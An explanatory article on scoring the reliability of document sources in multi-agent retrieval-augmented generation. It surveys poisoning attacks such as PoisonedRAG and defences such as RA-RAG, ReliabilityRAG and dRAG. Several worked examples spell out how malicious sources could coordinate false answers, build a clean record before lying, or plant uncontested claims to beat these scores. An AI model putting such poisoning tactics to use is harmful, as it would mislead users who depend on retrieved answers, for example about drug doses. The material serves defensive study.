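# Scoring the reliability of sources over repeated rounds in multi-agent retrieval systems

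## What is a source reliability score, and why keep one across rounds?

A source reliability score is a number that an AI system keeps for each supplier of its documents and updates from one question to the next, based on what that supplier has sent. These scores are used in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a language model answers questions using documents that a search step fetches, as well as what it learnt in training. Some suppliers may be malicious, and the score is meant to distinguish them from honest ones so that the system can give their documents less weight or leave them out.

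Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. In their system, a retriever turned the question and every stored passage into vectors (lists of numbers, arranged so that texts on similar topics lie close together) and scored each passage by the inner product of its vector with the question's. A generator, also a language model, then wrote the answer with the highest-scoring passages as context. Standard RAG still has this outline, according to *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks and defences by Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026). All the passages in the 2020 system came from one copy of Wikipedia, cut into 21 million chunks of 100 words, so the system did not have to decide which supplier to trust.

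### Retrieval from many sources

The question of source reliability arises when separate parties hold the documents. Here, a source is anything that supplies documents under one identity: a website, an institution's database, an account, or a software agent that runs its own searches. *Combating Knowledge Corruption in Agent Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical arrangement. A coordinating server sends the query to every source, and each source searches its own holdings and returns its most relevant documents, five in the paper's experiments. The server pools these documents, and the language model must answer from them alone, even if it already learned the answer in training. The paper's main example is medicine, where clinical notes stay inside the institutions that wrote them. A round consists of one query, the documents returned for it, and the score update that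 follows.

Some designs query only some of their sources each time. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) describes a system in which the server samples sources for each query, giving those that have proved more useful a higher chance of selection. The server ranks the documents they return, answers from the best few, and then updates the usefulness and reliability scores of the sources that supplied those few.

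The later arithmetic uses an example with ten sources, six benign (B1 to B6) and four malicious (M1 to M4). Each source returns five documents a round, so the pool holds thirty documents from benign sources and twenty from malicious ones. The server isn't told which sources are malicious and has only the ten identities and the documents that arrive under them. Wang and colleagues assume for their defence that malicious sources are a minority, and here they make up 40 per cent. A source is malicious because of the aim of whoever runs it, so M1 may well send four true documents and one false one.

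### How false documents get in, and why relevance does not stop them

Poisoning means placing false or harmful documents where a retrieval system will fetch them. Most later work starts from the attack in *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024). The attacker picks a question and the wrong answer that the system should give to it. In one example, the question is "who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and the wrong answer is Tim Cook. The retriever must rank the poisoned text among the top results for the question, and the language model must give the wrong answer when it has the text as context. These conditions can conflict, since a text that only repeats the question would rank very high but would not mislead the model. Zou and colleagues therefore wrote each text in two pieces joined end to end, one to match the question and one to carry the falsehood.

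On Natural Questions, a standard set of questions for testing these systems, adding only five poisoned texts per question to 2,681,468 clean ones produced the attacker's answer 97 per cent of the time, although the attacker could neither inspect nor query the retriever. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a later attack that needs only one text per question. Zou and colleagues mention that poisoned texts could get in through edits to Wikipedia pages, fake news, malicious websites, and insiders who can write to a company's private store.

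The attacker's task is even easier in the ten-source example. M1 chooses which documents it returns, so its five documents enter the pool without having to outrank any from the other nine collections. If the server then ranks the whole pool by relevance and passes on the top five, all five could come from the malicious sources, which can word their documents to match the query.

Relevance ranking does little against this because it measures how closely a text matches a question, and a false answer can match as closely as a true one. Two sentences that give a drug's maximum dose as 40 mg and 400 mg are nearly identical. Retrievers often fail even to rank documents that contain an answer above documents that don't. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested several retrievers on pairs of documents, one that held the answer and a foil that did not. For a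 question about the publisher of a video game, the foil repeated the game's title three times and named no publisher, while the other document named the publisher in the middle of unrelated text. Even the best retrievers ranked the document with the answer higher in fewer than 10 per cent of such pairs. The paper made the pairs hard by combining several known retriever weaknesses in one foil, but an attacker can build documents in the same way.

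The retriever's background knowledge also affects its scores. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, compared passages that were identical except for the answer they contained. In all eight retrievers they tested, the more probable one answer was than the other under the retriever's underlying language model, the more the retriever tended to favour the passage with that answer (correlations between 0.21 and 0.52). A weaker effect, between 0.13 and 0.30, remained when the passage with the familiar answer stated the wrong relation. The passages were short template sentences, which are simpler than real documents. Still, a preference for familiar answers does not protect against a falsehood about a familiar name, and it puts a true document that reports a recent change at a disadvantage.

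False context can leave a model less accurate than no context would. In *MIRAGE*, Eletter, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a language model introduce small errors into passages from web searches, such as a changed year or a reversed court verdict, while keeping the text fluent and on topic. They then gave the altered passages to question-answering models. GPT-4o-mini's factual accuracy score, averaged over four sets of questions, was 75.88 per cent with no passages. It fell to 53.88 per cent when half the passages were false and to 39.87 per cent when all were.

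In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) doubt that the many filters that look for anomalous text will be enough to catch poisoned documents, because much of the newer poison is fluent and fits the collection around it. Of the 64 attack papers in their survey, 42 are about poisoning the stored knowledge before retrieval, but only 4 of the 56 defence papers focus mainly on that point, through measures such as integrity and provenance checks. A source reliability score requires provenance, the record of which source a document came from, because the score draws on what else the same source has sent.

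### Documents, sources and agents

A multi-agent retrieval system can score documents, sources and agents. Document credibility is a score from 0 to 1 for one document in one round. Source reliability is a running score for a supplier of documents, carried over from round to round. Agent credibility is the same kind of running score for an agent that reads documents, answers questions or votes on answers. Wang and colleagues, for instance, compute a credibility score for every document and use each source's average to update its reliability score.

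It is easy to confuse a source's honesty, the accuracy of the document it sends, and the correctness of the answer an agent takes from that document, and the result can be badly wrong. Suppose the query asks for the maximum daily dose of a drug, which current guidance puts at 40 mg. B1, an honest hospital, sends an outdated leaflet that gives 60 mg. M1 sends an accurate copy of the current guidance because its operator wants a good record to exploit later. B2 sends the same guidance in good faith, but the agent that reads B2's copy drops a digit and answers 4 mg.

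A source's reliability can differ from the credibility of the document it supplies. B1 deserves a high reliability score even though its leaflet deserves low credibility, while M1 deserves a low score even though its guidance is correct. B2 and its document are both sound, but the reading agent made an error with the document. A server that gave each document the score of its source would accept B1's old leaflet and reject M1's correct guidance. A server that scored sources on this round alone would lower B1's score and raise M1's. If it also attributed the wrong answer to the document behind it, it would lower B2's score for the reading agent's mistake.

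### Scores assigned in advance

The simplest way to get source scores is to write them down before the first query. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, did so for health information. They gave each type of source a fixed weight: 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government, 0.75 for established news, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for user-generated text and 0.30 for AI-generated text, with a few more in between. The system fetches fifteen candidates by similarity, multiplies each similarity by the weight of the source type, and keeps the top five:

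score(query, document) = similarity(query, document) × weight(source type)

An AI-generated post with a similarity of 0.80 therefore scores 0.24, lower than a peer-reviewed article with a similarity of 0.50, which scores 0.475.

The test was small, with ten queries and 120 documents, ten of them written to mislead. The share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 0.48 to 0.72, but the share of misleading documents only fell from 0.32 to 0.28, or from sixteen of the fifty places to fourteen. Four queries improved by one document, four stayed the same and two got worse. There was no significance test, and a difference of two documents would be very unlikely to pass one. The conditions also favoured the method, since every misleading document carried one of the two lowest-trust labels among the named types. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon point out that an attacker who knew the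 scheme could label a false document as peer-reviewed. This would raise its multiplier from 0.30 to 0.95, so the scheme would help the document it was meant to push down.

Eletter and colleagues use assigned trust more sparingly. Their scoring includes a weak prior for the web domain a claim comes from but gives more weight to agreement between documents, so that no single trusted domain can override broad disagreement. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem in which an agent writes its own conclusions into a store and later reads them back. Marking where each record came from changed the outcome only when the mark correlated with truth.

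Assigned scores have the clear advantage of being available in the first round, when no source has a record. Their weakness in the ten-source example is that each score applies to a kind of source rather than to an individual source. If B1 and M1 both present themselves as hospital databases, they get the same weight, and nothing either source does will change it.

### What accumulation adds, and what it presupposes

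A score built from a source's behaviour over repeated rounds can distinguish between two sources of the same kind. This works even when each document provides only weak evidence, because many weak verdicts on the same source add up.

Suppose a document checker flags 60 per cent of the documents from malicious sources and 40 per cent of those from benign ones. A server that judged each source by whether a single document was flagged would be right 60 per cent of the time. If it used the majority result from all five of a source's documents in a round, it would be right 68 per cent of the time. After ten rounds it would have fifty results for each source, and the majority (with a coin toss for ties) would be right 92 per cent of the time, rising to 98 per cent after twenty rounds. Accuracy improves even though the checker does not, because the expected difference in flags between a malicious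 and a benign source grows in proportion to the number of documents, while chance variation grows only with the square root of that number. At 92 per cent, the server would still misjudge slightly under one source in ten, on average. These figures assume that the checker's errors on different documents are independent.

That last assumption is often doubtful. Wang and colleagues note that patients at a specialised cancer centre differ considerably from those at a general hospital. A checker that treats unusual content as suspicious would flag the cancer centre in every round for the same reason, and pooling those verdicts would increase confidence in the mistake. Pooling helps only if the verdicts are at least slightly related to the truth. If the checker flags reliable and unreliable sources equally often, more verdicts will not help tell them apart.

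The source must also keep its identity, because its record is attached to its name. If M1 can drop its account after ten rounds and come back as M5, the fifty verdicts against M1 are useless. Switching identities this way would be much harder for a hospital than for an anonymous web account.

The system also has to draw on the same source repeatedly. A specialist source that has something to offer on one query in fifty will have supplied five documents by the fiftieth round, while B1 will have supplied 250. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* describes a design that updates a source's score only in rounds where its documents reach the final selection, so a source that the server rarely samples keeps an old score for a long time. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon had the same problem when they updated their weights after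 each query. Although the update used the documents' true labels, which no working system would have, the weights for user-generated and AI-generated text ended at their starting values because no document of either type had reached the top five.

Finally, past behaviour has to help predict future behaviour. This is a reasonable assumption for an honest database, as its staff and procedures change slowly. For a malicious source, it depends on what the attacker wants. M1 could send accurate documents for twenty rounds and a false one in the twenty-first, when its score is at its highest.

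## Can agreement among sources reveal which ones are reliable?

Before the server in the ten-source example can score any source, it needs evidence about its documents, which it can usually get only by comparing the sources' answers with each other. It starts without the right answers, so it can't count how often each source gives them. It also has no list of reliable sources whose answers it could accept as right.

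Database researchers worked on this problem before RAG existed. In *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2015) examined stock and flight data from many websites. They expected the data to be fairly clean but found a large amount of inconsistency. Truth discovery methods settle such conflicts while estimating how far to trust each source. According to *From Appearance to Essence* (2017), which compares twelve of these methods, they generally share the principle that a source earns a high trust score if it often gives true values, and a value is more likely to count as true if it comes from highly trusted sources. Because this definition is circular, a common approach described in *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) is to estimate the true values, use them to estimate the sources' weights, and repeat both steps with the updated weights until the results stop changing.

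### From a plain vote to a weighted one

The idea that agreement among sources can reveal which ones are reliable goes back at least to Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They considered patient records, where several observers may record the same fact differently and nobody knows the true response, and showed how to estimate each observer's error rates. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which they called "slow but sure", starts from a guess at the true responses, estimates each observer's error rates as if the guess were right, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats.

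Li and Yu (2014), in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing*, proposed a simpler procedure for paid online workers who label images or answer other questions with a fixed list of possible answers. Every worker begins with a weight of 1, so the first pass is a plain majority vote on each question. The procedure then estimates each worker's accuracy, w, as the share of that worker's answers that match the winning ones. The new weight is

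weight = L × w − 1

where L is the number of possible answers. The vote runs again with these weights, and the two steps alternate. A worker who guesses at random is right 1/L of the time and so has a weight of zero, while a worker who does worse than chance has a negative weight.

Suppose sources B1, M1 and M2 answer twenty questions, each with four possible answers. B1 matches the winning answer on eighteen of them, and M1 and M2 match it on six each. B1's weight becomes 4 × 0.9 − 1 = 2.6, and the other two get 4 × 0.3 − 1 = 0.2 each. On a question where M1 and M2 had outvoted B1 by two to one, B1 now wins by 2.6 to 0.4. This change raises B1's estimated accuracy and lowers theirs, which affects the next vote.

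If the true accuracies were known and all answers were equally common, the best weight would be the logarithm of (L − 1)w/(1 − w). This weight goes to infinity as w approaches 1, so a single worker whose accuracy is overestimated could dominate the vote. Li and Yu use a straight-line approximation of this weight, which is less sensitive to such errors. In their simulations, it reached the same accuracy as EM with much less computation.

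Both procedures can settle on answers and scores that support each other but are wrong, so much depends on the first vote. Li and Yu proved that, with very many workers whose mistakes spread evenly over the wrong answers, a plain majority is almost always right if the workers' average accuracy is above 1/L, where L is the number of possible answers, and almost always wrong if it is below. They also proved an error bound for a single round of reweighting on questions with two possible answers. With ten workers, the bound applies only if average accuracy is at least 0.78. Six honest sources that are right 90 per cent of the time and four malicious ones that are right 10 per cent of the time average 0.58, so the bound does not apply to them. The procedure may still work in that case, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

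### How RA-RAG scores its sources

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) adapts Li and Yu's procedure to RAG in a system called Reliability-Aware RAG (RA-RAG). RA-RAG estimates the scores in one batch before it answers any user. It first turns claims in the sources' documents into questions. For example, the claim that 5G networks cause COVID-19 becomes the question "What causes COVID-19?". For each question, the system searches every source separately, and the language model writes one answer per source, using only that source's documents, or replies "I don't know".

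A filter then checks each answer against the documents using AlignScore, a model that rates how consistent a statement is with a text, and replaces any answer that scores below 0.1 with "I don't know". The filter is useful because language models often answer from memory when the documents don't help. On TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B gave the correct answer 26 per cent of the time from irrelevant documents and an invented one 23 per cent of the time. With the filter, "I don't know" rose from 51 to 91 per cent of replies to irrelevant documents, while correct answers from factual documents fell only from 96 to 94 per cent.

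Without the filter, a source with no relevant documents would get credit or blame for answers the model gave from memory. Hwang and colleagues tested this with one reliable source and four malicious ones that rarely had relevant documents. Accuracy was 49.0 per cent without the filter and 53.7 per cent with it. A vote that used the sources' true reliabilities reached 54.1 per cent. The filter would probably also catch the misreading of 40 mg as 4 mg in B2's drug guidance.

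Next, the system groups answers that mean the same thing, so that "November 2018" and "11/2018" count as votes for one answer. It puts answers in one group if each implies the other according to a natural language inference model, which judges whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The groups then compete in a weighted vote, starting with equal weights. "I don't know" casts no vote. A source's reliability is the share of its answers that match the winners:

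w = answers that match the winning answer ÷ answers other than "I don't know"

A source's weight in the next vote is v = N × w − 1, where N is the number of sources and w is the source's reliability. N takes the place of Li and Yu's L because an open question has no fixed list of answers, and N sources can give at most N different ones. Subtracting 1 has little effect when N is large. With 1,000 sources, reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 become weights of 899 and 299, so the ratio stays close to three to one. Hwang and colleagues note that a smaller factor can replace N in such cases.

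In the paper's worked example, the question is when season 8 of the television series *Shameless* comes back. Three of six sources reply "I don't know", two give November 2018, and one gives the correct date, November 2017. A plain vote picks the wrong date by two to one. In the weighted vote, each source's weight is 6 times its estimated reliability, minus 1. The two sources that gave the wrong date have estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32, so their weights are 0.56 and 0.92, or 1.48 together. The source that gave the correct date has an estimated reliability of 0.89 and a weight of 4.34, so the correct date wins. It would also have won if the votes had been weighted by the reliabilities themselves, by 0.89 to 0.58, but the rescaling raises the ratio from about 1.5 to nearly 3. The estimates were close to the three sources' true reliabilities, which were 0.26, 0.29 and 0.86.

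To answer a user's question, RA-RAG queries sources from the highest weight down and stops once four of them have given an answer. With 1,000 sources, this cut the average number of model calls per question from 1,000 to 8.66, while accuracy fell only from 78.0 to 76.8 per cent. Stopping early also makes a wrong score more harmful, because a source near the bottom of the list may never be consulted.

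### Why RA-RAG survived a malicious majority

To test the method under attack, Hwang and colleagues built sets of nine sources. Each honest source gave true information with probability 0.9 and each malicious one with probability 0.1, and every source had relevant documents for 60 per cent of questions. They used 200 questions to estimate reliability and another 1,400 to test the answers, and averaged the results over ten trials. These are the accuracies, in per cent, for Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions:

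| Malicious sources among nine | Ordinary RAG | Plain vote | RA-RAG | Vote with true reliabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2 | 74.0 | 73.7 | 74.5 |
| 2 | 55.3 | 71.9 | 73.1 | 73.6 |
| 3 | 50.3 | 68.6 | 71.7 | 71.9 |
| 4 | 45.8 | 63.4 | 69.6 | 69.9 |
| 5 | 40.9 | 55.7 | 67.2 | 67.0 |
| 6 | 35.9 | 45.4 | 62.7 | 62.9 |
| 7 | 29.4 | 32.7 | 55.8 | 55.8 |

RA-RAG stayed within one percentage point of the vote that used the true reliabilities, so the lack of labelled answers had almost no effect on its performance. With only one malicious source, there was little to gain, and the plain vote did marginally better. With seven, RA-RAG led the plain vote by 23 points here, by 24 on TriviaQA (72.2 against 47.7) and by 17 on HotpotQA (55.7 against 38.2). Part of RA-RAG's own decline comes from missing information, because when only two honest sources remain and each covers 60 per cent of questions,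 neither has relevant information on 16 per cent of them.

Agreement could identify two honest sources among seven malicious ones because of how the benchmark generates falsehoods. Hwang and colleagues prepared nine different false answers for each question, and every source giving false information drew one of them at random, independently of the others. A malicious source gave the true answer with probability 0.1, so it gave each of the nine false answers with probability 0.1 too, which is equivalent to guessing at random among ten options.

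Random guesses seldom agree. If all nine sources answer a question and seven are malicious and guess at random, the true answer gets 2.5 votes on average and each false answer gets 0.72, ignoring mistakes by the language model. The average accuracy of the nine is 0.28, well above the 1/10 that Li and Yu's result requires for ten possible answers. If the seven had instead agreed on one false answer per question, that answer would have averaged 6.3 votes against 2.5 for the true one.

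The table is therefore good evidence that RA-RAG can cope with a large number of unreliable sources. But it is little evidence of how RA-RAG would handle an organised attack, in which the attacker wants one particular answer, as in the *PoisonedRAG* attacks, and has good reason to repeat it from every source it controls. On yes/no questions, malicious sources don't need to coordinate, because there is only one wrong answer. The threshold for average accuracy is then 1/2, and the average for nine sources like those in this benchmark would fall below it once five were malicious.

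### Estimates for real sources

Hwang and colleagues also estimated the reliability of three real sources. Two were politicians whose claims the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. The third was a breaking-news account on X, and the researchers checked its posts themselves against fact-checking sites. For each claim, GPT-4o-mini answered a question of the form "Is it true that …?" using the top twenty results from Google News.

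| Source | Claims | Estimated reliability | True reliability | Verdicts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 388 | 0.175 | 0.165 | 94.9% |
| Politician B | 104 | 0.539 | 0.606 | 93.2% |
| Account on X | 244 | 0.660 | 0.738 | 79.5% |

The estimates ranked the three sources correctly and were off by at most 0.08. About one in five verdicts on the X account's posts was wrong, but the errors partly cancelled out because the system accepted some false posts and rejected some true ones. A source's score can therefore be fairly accurate even when the verdicts behind it are too unreliable to use individually. When Hwang and colleagues resampled the claims so that between 10 and 90 per cent were true, the estimates for the account had a correlation of 0.99 with the actual share of true claims.

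These were favourable conditions. PolitiFact only rates claims that journalists have examined, so the search results may well have included the fact-check itself, and nobody was poisoning Google News to protect the three sources. The paper acknowledges that the method is harder to apply to specialised topics, which have few other references to compare with. It also warns that a batch of scores goes out of date, and that a reliable account could suddenly start spreading falsehoods if someone hacked it.

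### The majority that matters is on each question

Wang and colleagues assume that malicious sources are a minority of all the sources on the list. But a vote counts only the sources that answer a particular question, and malicious ones can make up an answer to any question. Suppose three of eight sources are malicious and give the same false answer to every question. If only two of the five honest sources cover a question, the malicious ones hold three of the five votes. Their answer wins, their reliability scores go up, and the scores of the two honest sources go down.

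Reweighting can sometimes repair the damage. Suppose all five honest sources answer 60 of 100 questions, the same two honest sources answer the other 40, and honest sources are always correct. In the first vote, the three malicious sources lose on the 60 questions and win on the 40, so each has a reliability of 0.40. The two honest sources that answered everything each score 0.60. With N = 8, the malicious weights add up to 6.6 and the weights of these two honest sources add up to 7.6, so the second vote corrects the 40 wrong results. But if the split were 50 and 50, the three malicious sources and these two honest ones would all score 0.50. Their weights would add up to 9 and 6 respectively, and every later vote would give the same wrong results.

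A careful attacker can do better by telling the truth on the 60 questions it would lose and lying only on the 40 it can win. The malicious sources then agree with the winning answer every time. Their combined weight is 21 against 7.6, and more rounds will not change the outcome.

The ten-source example shows that repeated voting can rank malicious sources above honest ones. If each of the six honest sources covers 60 per cent of questions, as in RA-RAG's benchmark, independently of the others, and the four malicious ones always agree on a false answer, the honest side averages 3.6 votes against four. In the first vote, the malicious side wins 46 per cent of questions, ties 31 per cent and loses 23 per cent. If ties split evenly, malicious sources score 0.61 and honest ones 0.51. The second vote moves the scores to 0.77 and 0.34, and in the third the malicious sources win every question, so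 they end with a reliability of 1 and the honest sources with 0. If the four had instead drawn their false answers at random from nine, three or more of them would have matched on fewer than 5 per cent of questions.

Agreement can reveal which sources are reliable only if the true answer has more support than any single false one on most of the questions used for scoring. This condition is stricter than an honest majority of sources. A server can count how many sources answered each question but can't verify how many were honest. An attacker who can create extra identities can add votes until the condition fails.

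### Copying and shared errors

Honest sources can also break the condition if they aren't independent. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009) addressed this problem in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, where one site's data may come from another. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues give examples of false reports that spread across several sources in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, including a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a second United Airlines bankruptcy that never happened. Ten sites that repeat such a report provide one piece of evidence, but a vote counts it ten times. Copies are not always easy to spot by comparing text because sources also reformat and modify what they take, as Srivastava points out in *In Search of Truth (on the Deep Web)*.

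If B3, B4 and B5 in the drug example had all taken their figure from the same outdated leaflet as B1, four honest sources would support 60 mg. B2 and B6, which reported the correct 40 mg, would lose the vote, and their scores would drop. M1, which also sent the current guidance, would lose points too.

One possible remedy is to look for pairs of sources that make the same mistakes. Shared errors are more informative than shared correct answers, since two good sources will agree most of the time anyway. If two independent sources are each wrong 10 per cent of the time and choose evenly among nine wrong answers, they will give the same wrong answer about once in 900 questions. Several such matches in 200 questions would strongly suggest copying or coordination. However, the server can only use the vote to judge which answers are wrong. In the ten-source example above, the malicious side ended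 up winning every question, so the honest sources would appear to be the ones that share errors.

Sources that have never copied from each other can still make the same errors. For example, several hospitals may follow the same outdated guideline. The language model can also misread a common phrase the same way in every source's documents, which would look like independent agreement. RA-RAG's filter can remove some of these misreadings, but it can't help when the documents themselves contain the shared mistake.

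### Specialists who are right alone

A score based on agreement also penalises an honest source for having information the others lack. Suppose B6 is a cancer centre that answers 50 questions, all correctly. The general hospitals agree with it on 30, but on the other 20 B6 has newer guidance and B1 and B2 both give the older figure. B6 then has a reliability of 30/50 = 0.60 and a weight of 10 × 0.60 − 1 = 5. If B1 and B2 match the winning answer on every question they answer, each has a weight of 9. The next time B6's newer guidance conflicts with their older guidance, B6 loses by 18 to 5, although it is the only one of the three that has always been right.

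In the *Shameless* example, the lone source with the correct date prevailed because it had a high score from other questions, on which other sources agreed with it. A specialist source has fewer chances to earn such a score because most of its documents cover topics on which the other sources have outdated information or none.

RA-RAG's formula has the opposite effect when the other sources don't answer. If only one source answers a question, its answer wins by default and counts as a match with the winner. A specialist benefits from this, but so would M1 if it filled its collection with invented claims about subjects that no other source covers. RA-RAG generates its questions from the sources' own documents, so only M1 could answer some of them, and each of those would raise its score. The server could prevent this by ignoring questions that only one source answers when it computes reliability.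 But honest specialists would then have little evidence behind their scores, and the server would have to treat their reliability as unknown.

### Looking for agreement within one round

A system can also use agreement to choose documents in a single round, without a record of past behaviour. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to defend search engines that write their answers with a language model. The language model first answers the query from each retrieved document alone. A natural language inference model then compares every pair of answers, and the system links two documents in a graph as contradictory if the probability of a contradiction is at least 0.5. The system looks for the largest set of documents in which no two contradict each other, and the language model writes the final answer from that set. SecureCollaRAG, a later system, also uses a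 graph to score agreement.

If several sets are equally large, the system uses the search ranking to choose between them. In one example with five documents, the sets {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 5} are both free of contradictions, and the system chooses the first because document 3 ranks above document 5. The "reliability" in the system's name is this ranking or a similar external signal, such as the number of citations. Shen and colleagues argue that search rankings are hard to manipulate because search engines have spent more than two decades fighting manipulation. The ten-source example lacks that protection, since M1 selects which of its documents to return.

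Shen and colleagues prove that if the inference model never makes a mistake and fewer than half of the documents are malicious, the largest consistent set contains exactly the benign ones. They also prove that if the model does make mistakes, the chance that any malicious document gets into the set shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows, provided that at most one fifth of the documents are malicious and the model's error rates stay below certain limits. With eight benign documents, for example, the model must wrongly report a contradiction in fewer than one in sixteen comparisons between them. The inference model they chose is about 91 per cent accurate on a standard test and 70 per cent accurate on one made deliberately difficult. These results suggest that the theorem's conditions could be hard to meet, although the tests don't directly measure the error rates it uses.

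With one document from each of the ten sources, four malicious documents are too many for the second guarantee but few enough for the first. If only three honest sources had anything relevant to send, their documents would lose to four malicious ones that agreed with each other, as in a vote, even if the system detected every contradiction. The basic version of ReliabilityRAG picks the largest set of documents that agree and uses the ranking only to break ties, so the four malicious documents would win even if they ranked last. A record from earlier rounds could help, and one version of ReliabilityRAG for large numbers of documents accepts reliability weights, which it uses to choose which documents to sample.

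## Can sources and agents be scored by the answers they lead to?

Agreement among sources misleads a server when a false answer has more support than the true one. Feedback on the server's answers avoids this problem because it comes from outside the group of sources. A user may mark an answer as right or wrong, or the server may have an expert-verified answer to compare it with. If M1 to M4 all give 400 mg as the maximum dose and a pharmacist marks the server's answer as wrong, their agreement no longer helps their scores.

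However, the verdict applies to the whole answer, which may draw on several documents, so the server has to work out how much credit or blame to give each one. This problem is known as credit assignment.

### How dRAG turns a verdict into scores

*A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* describes dRAG, a system that assigns credit after every query. Once the language model has answered, dRAG estimates how much each sentence in the selected documents mattered, and it has two ways of doing so.

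The first works without a known correct answer and uses the Shapley value, a concept from game theory. A player's Shapley value is the amount the player adds to a team's result, averaged over the teams the player could join. In dRAG the players are the sentences of one document. The language model answers the question from various subsets of these sentences, and the system measures how similar each answer is to the answer from the full document:

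importance(x) = average of [F(s with x) − F(s)]

Here s is a subset without sentence x, and F(s) is the similarity between the answer from s and the answer from the full document.

The second method, RORA, requires the correct answer. It measures how much easier the sentence makes that answer to predict:

importance(x) = H(correct answer | question) − H(correct answer | question and x)

H is the uncertainty of a separately trained model, so a sentence has negative importance if it makes the correct answer harder for that model to predict. In one example, the question is who got the first Nobel prize in physics. The document's first sentence, which names Wilhelm Röntgen, scores 0.36 by the Shapley method and 1.08 by RORA. The next sentence, about John Bardeen's two prizes, scores 0 by the Shapley method and −1.22 by RORA.

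The document's score, f(d), is the average of its sentences' Shapley values or, with RORA, the highest sentence score. Each source with a document in the final selection then gains or loses that amount:

R ← R + f(d) if the answer is correct

R ← R − f(d) if the answer is wrong

If the Röntgen document had three sentences with Shapley values of 0.36, 0 and 0, f(d) would be 0.12. A source with a reliability score of 10 would rise to 10.12 after a correct answer and fall to 9.88 after a wrong one.

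Language models sometimes ignore the documents and answer from memory, so dRAG also keeps a usefulness score, U. If the documents support the answer, U rises by f(d), and R changes as above. If they don't, U falls by f(d) and R stays the same. Usefulness determines how likely the server is to query a source, while reliability affects the ranking of the documents that come back:

final score = (1 − α) × relevance score + α × normalised R

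Normalisation rescales the reliability scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The weight α sets how much reliability counts relative to relevance.

### Results with six polluted sources

The experiments used Natural Questions and six sources, A to F, with pollution levels of 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 per cent. In one setting, all six sources held the same documents, and pollution was the share of correct-answer tokens (words or parts of words) that were replaced with random ones. In the other, each source held different documents, and pollution was the share of its documents that were bad. The cleanest source in this second setting had only about a third of the 3,197 good documents.

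Every source started with reliability and usefulness scores of 10. For each query, dRAG sampled five of the six sources, took three documents from each and answered from the best two of the fifteen documents. The pooled system held all the documents in one place and kept no scores. These are the accuracies, in per cent, after 500 warm-up queries.

| Model and type of pollution | Pooled, polluted | dRAG, Shapley | dRAG, RORA | Pooled, clean |
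|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, same documents | 30.56 | 42.69 | 49.90 | 44.24 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, different documents | 28.74 | 30.60 | 29.90 | 44.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, same documents | 37.37 | 46.58 | 43.30 | 49.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, different documents | 34.38 | 37.37 | 37.24 | 49.03 |

When all sources held the same documents, the Shapley version recovered 89 per cent of the accuracy the 3B model had lost to pollution, and 79 per cent for the 8B model. It recovered only 12 and 20 per cent when the sources held different documents. RORA's result of 49.90 is also odd, because it is higher than the pooled system's result on clean documents, and avoiding pollution alone shouldn't achieve that. The paper doesn't explain this or give margins of error.

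The gap between the two settings arises because the server can rely on the cleanest source for everything if every source has a version of the relevant document, but not if the sources hold different documents. In that case, the most reliable source often has nothing relevant, and its high reliability score pushes its irrelevant documents up the ranking. The experiments therefore used an α of 0.2 instead of 0.5 in that setting. The paper suggests training a classifier to decide, for each query, whether reliability should affect the ranking.

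With the 8B model and the same documents in every source, source A supplied about 40 per cent of the documents used in the first 100 queries and over 80 per cent from query 501 onwards. The combined share of B, C and D fell from roughly 60 per cent to under 20 per cent, so E and F must have supplied almost nothing throughout. A's reliability score rose steadily, while the other sources' scores stayed near their starting value or fell slightly.

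These scores are good at picking out one clean source, but they are little help in identifying which of the others are bad. A source that the server has hardly used keeps a score close to 10 however polluted it is, and so would an honest newcomer. The server therefore could not use these scores to set a sensible threshold for excluding malicious sources. The pollution was also random, so the bad sources, like those in RA-RAG's benchmark, had no false answer in common.

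### Why a true document can lose points

In the drug example, suppose dRAG selects B2's current guidance, which gives 40 mg, and a document from M1 that gives 400 mg. The model answers 400 mg, and the pharmacist marks it wrong. Both sources lose points, although B2's document was correct. If the model had answered 40 mg, both would have gained points, including M1, whose document was false.

The Shapley values don't prevent this because dRAG computes them within each document separately. Exact Shapley values for a document's sentences add up to the document's total effect on the model's answer. If dRAG's estimates were exact, a document's average would therefore be that effect divided by its number of sentences. A false document can change the answer as much as a true one. A short document would also get a larger score than a long one with the same effect.

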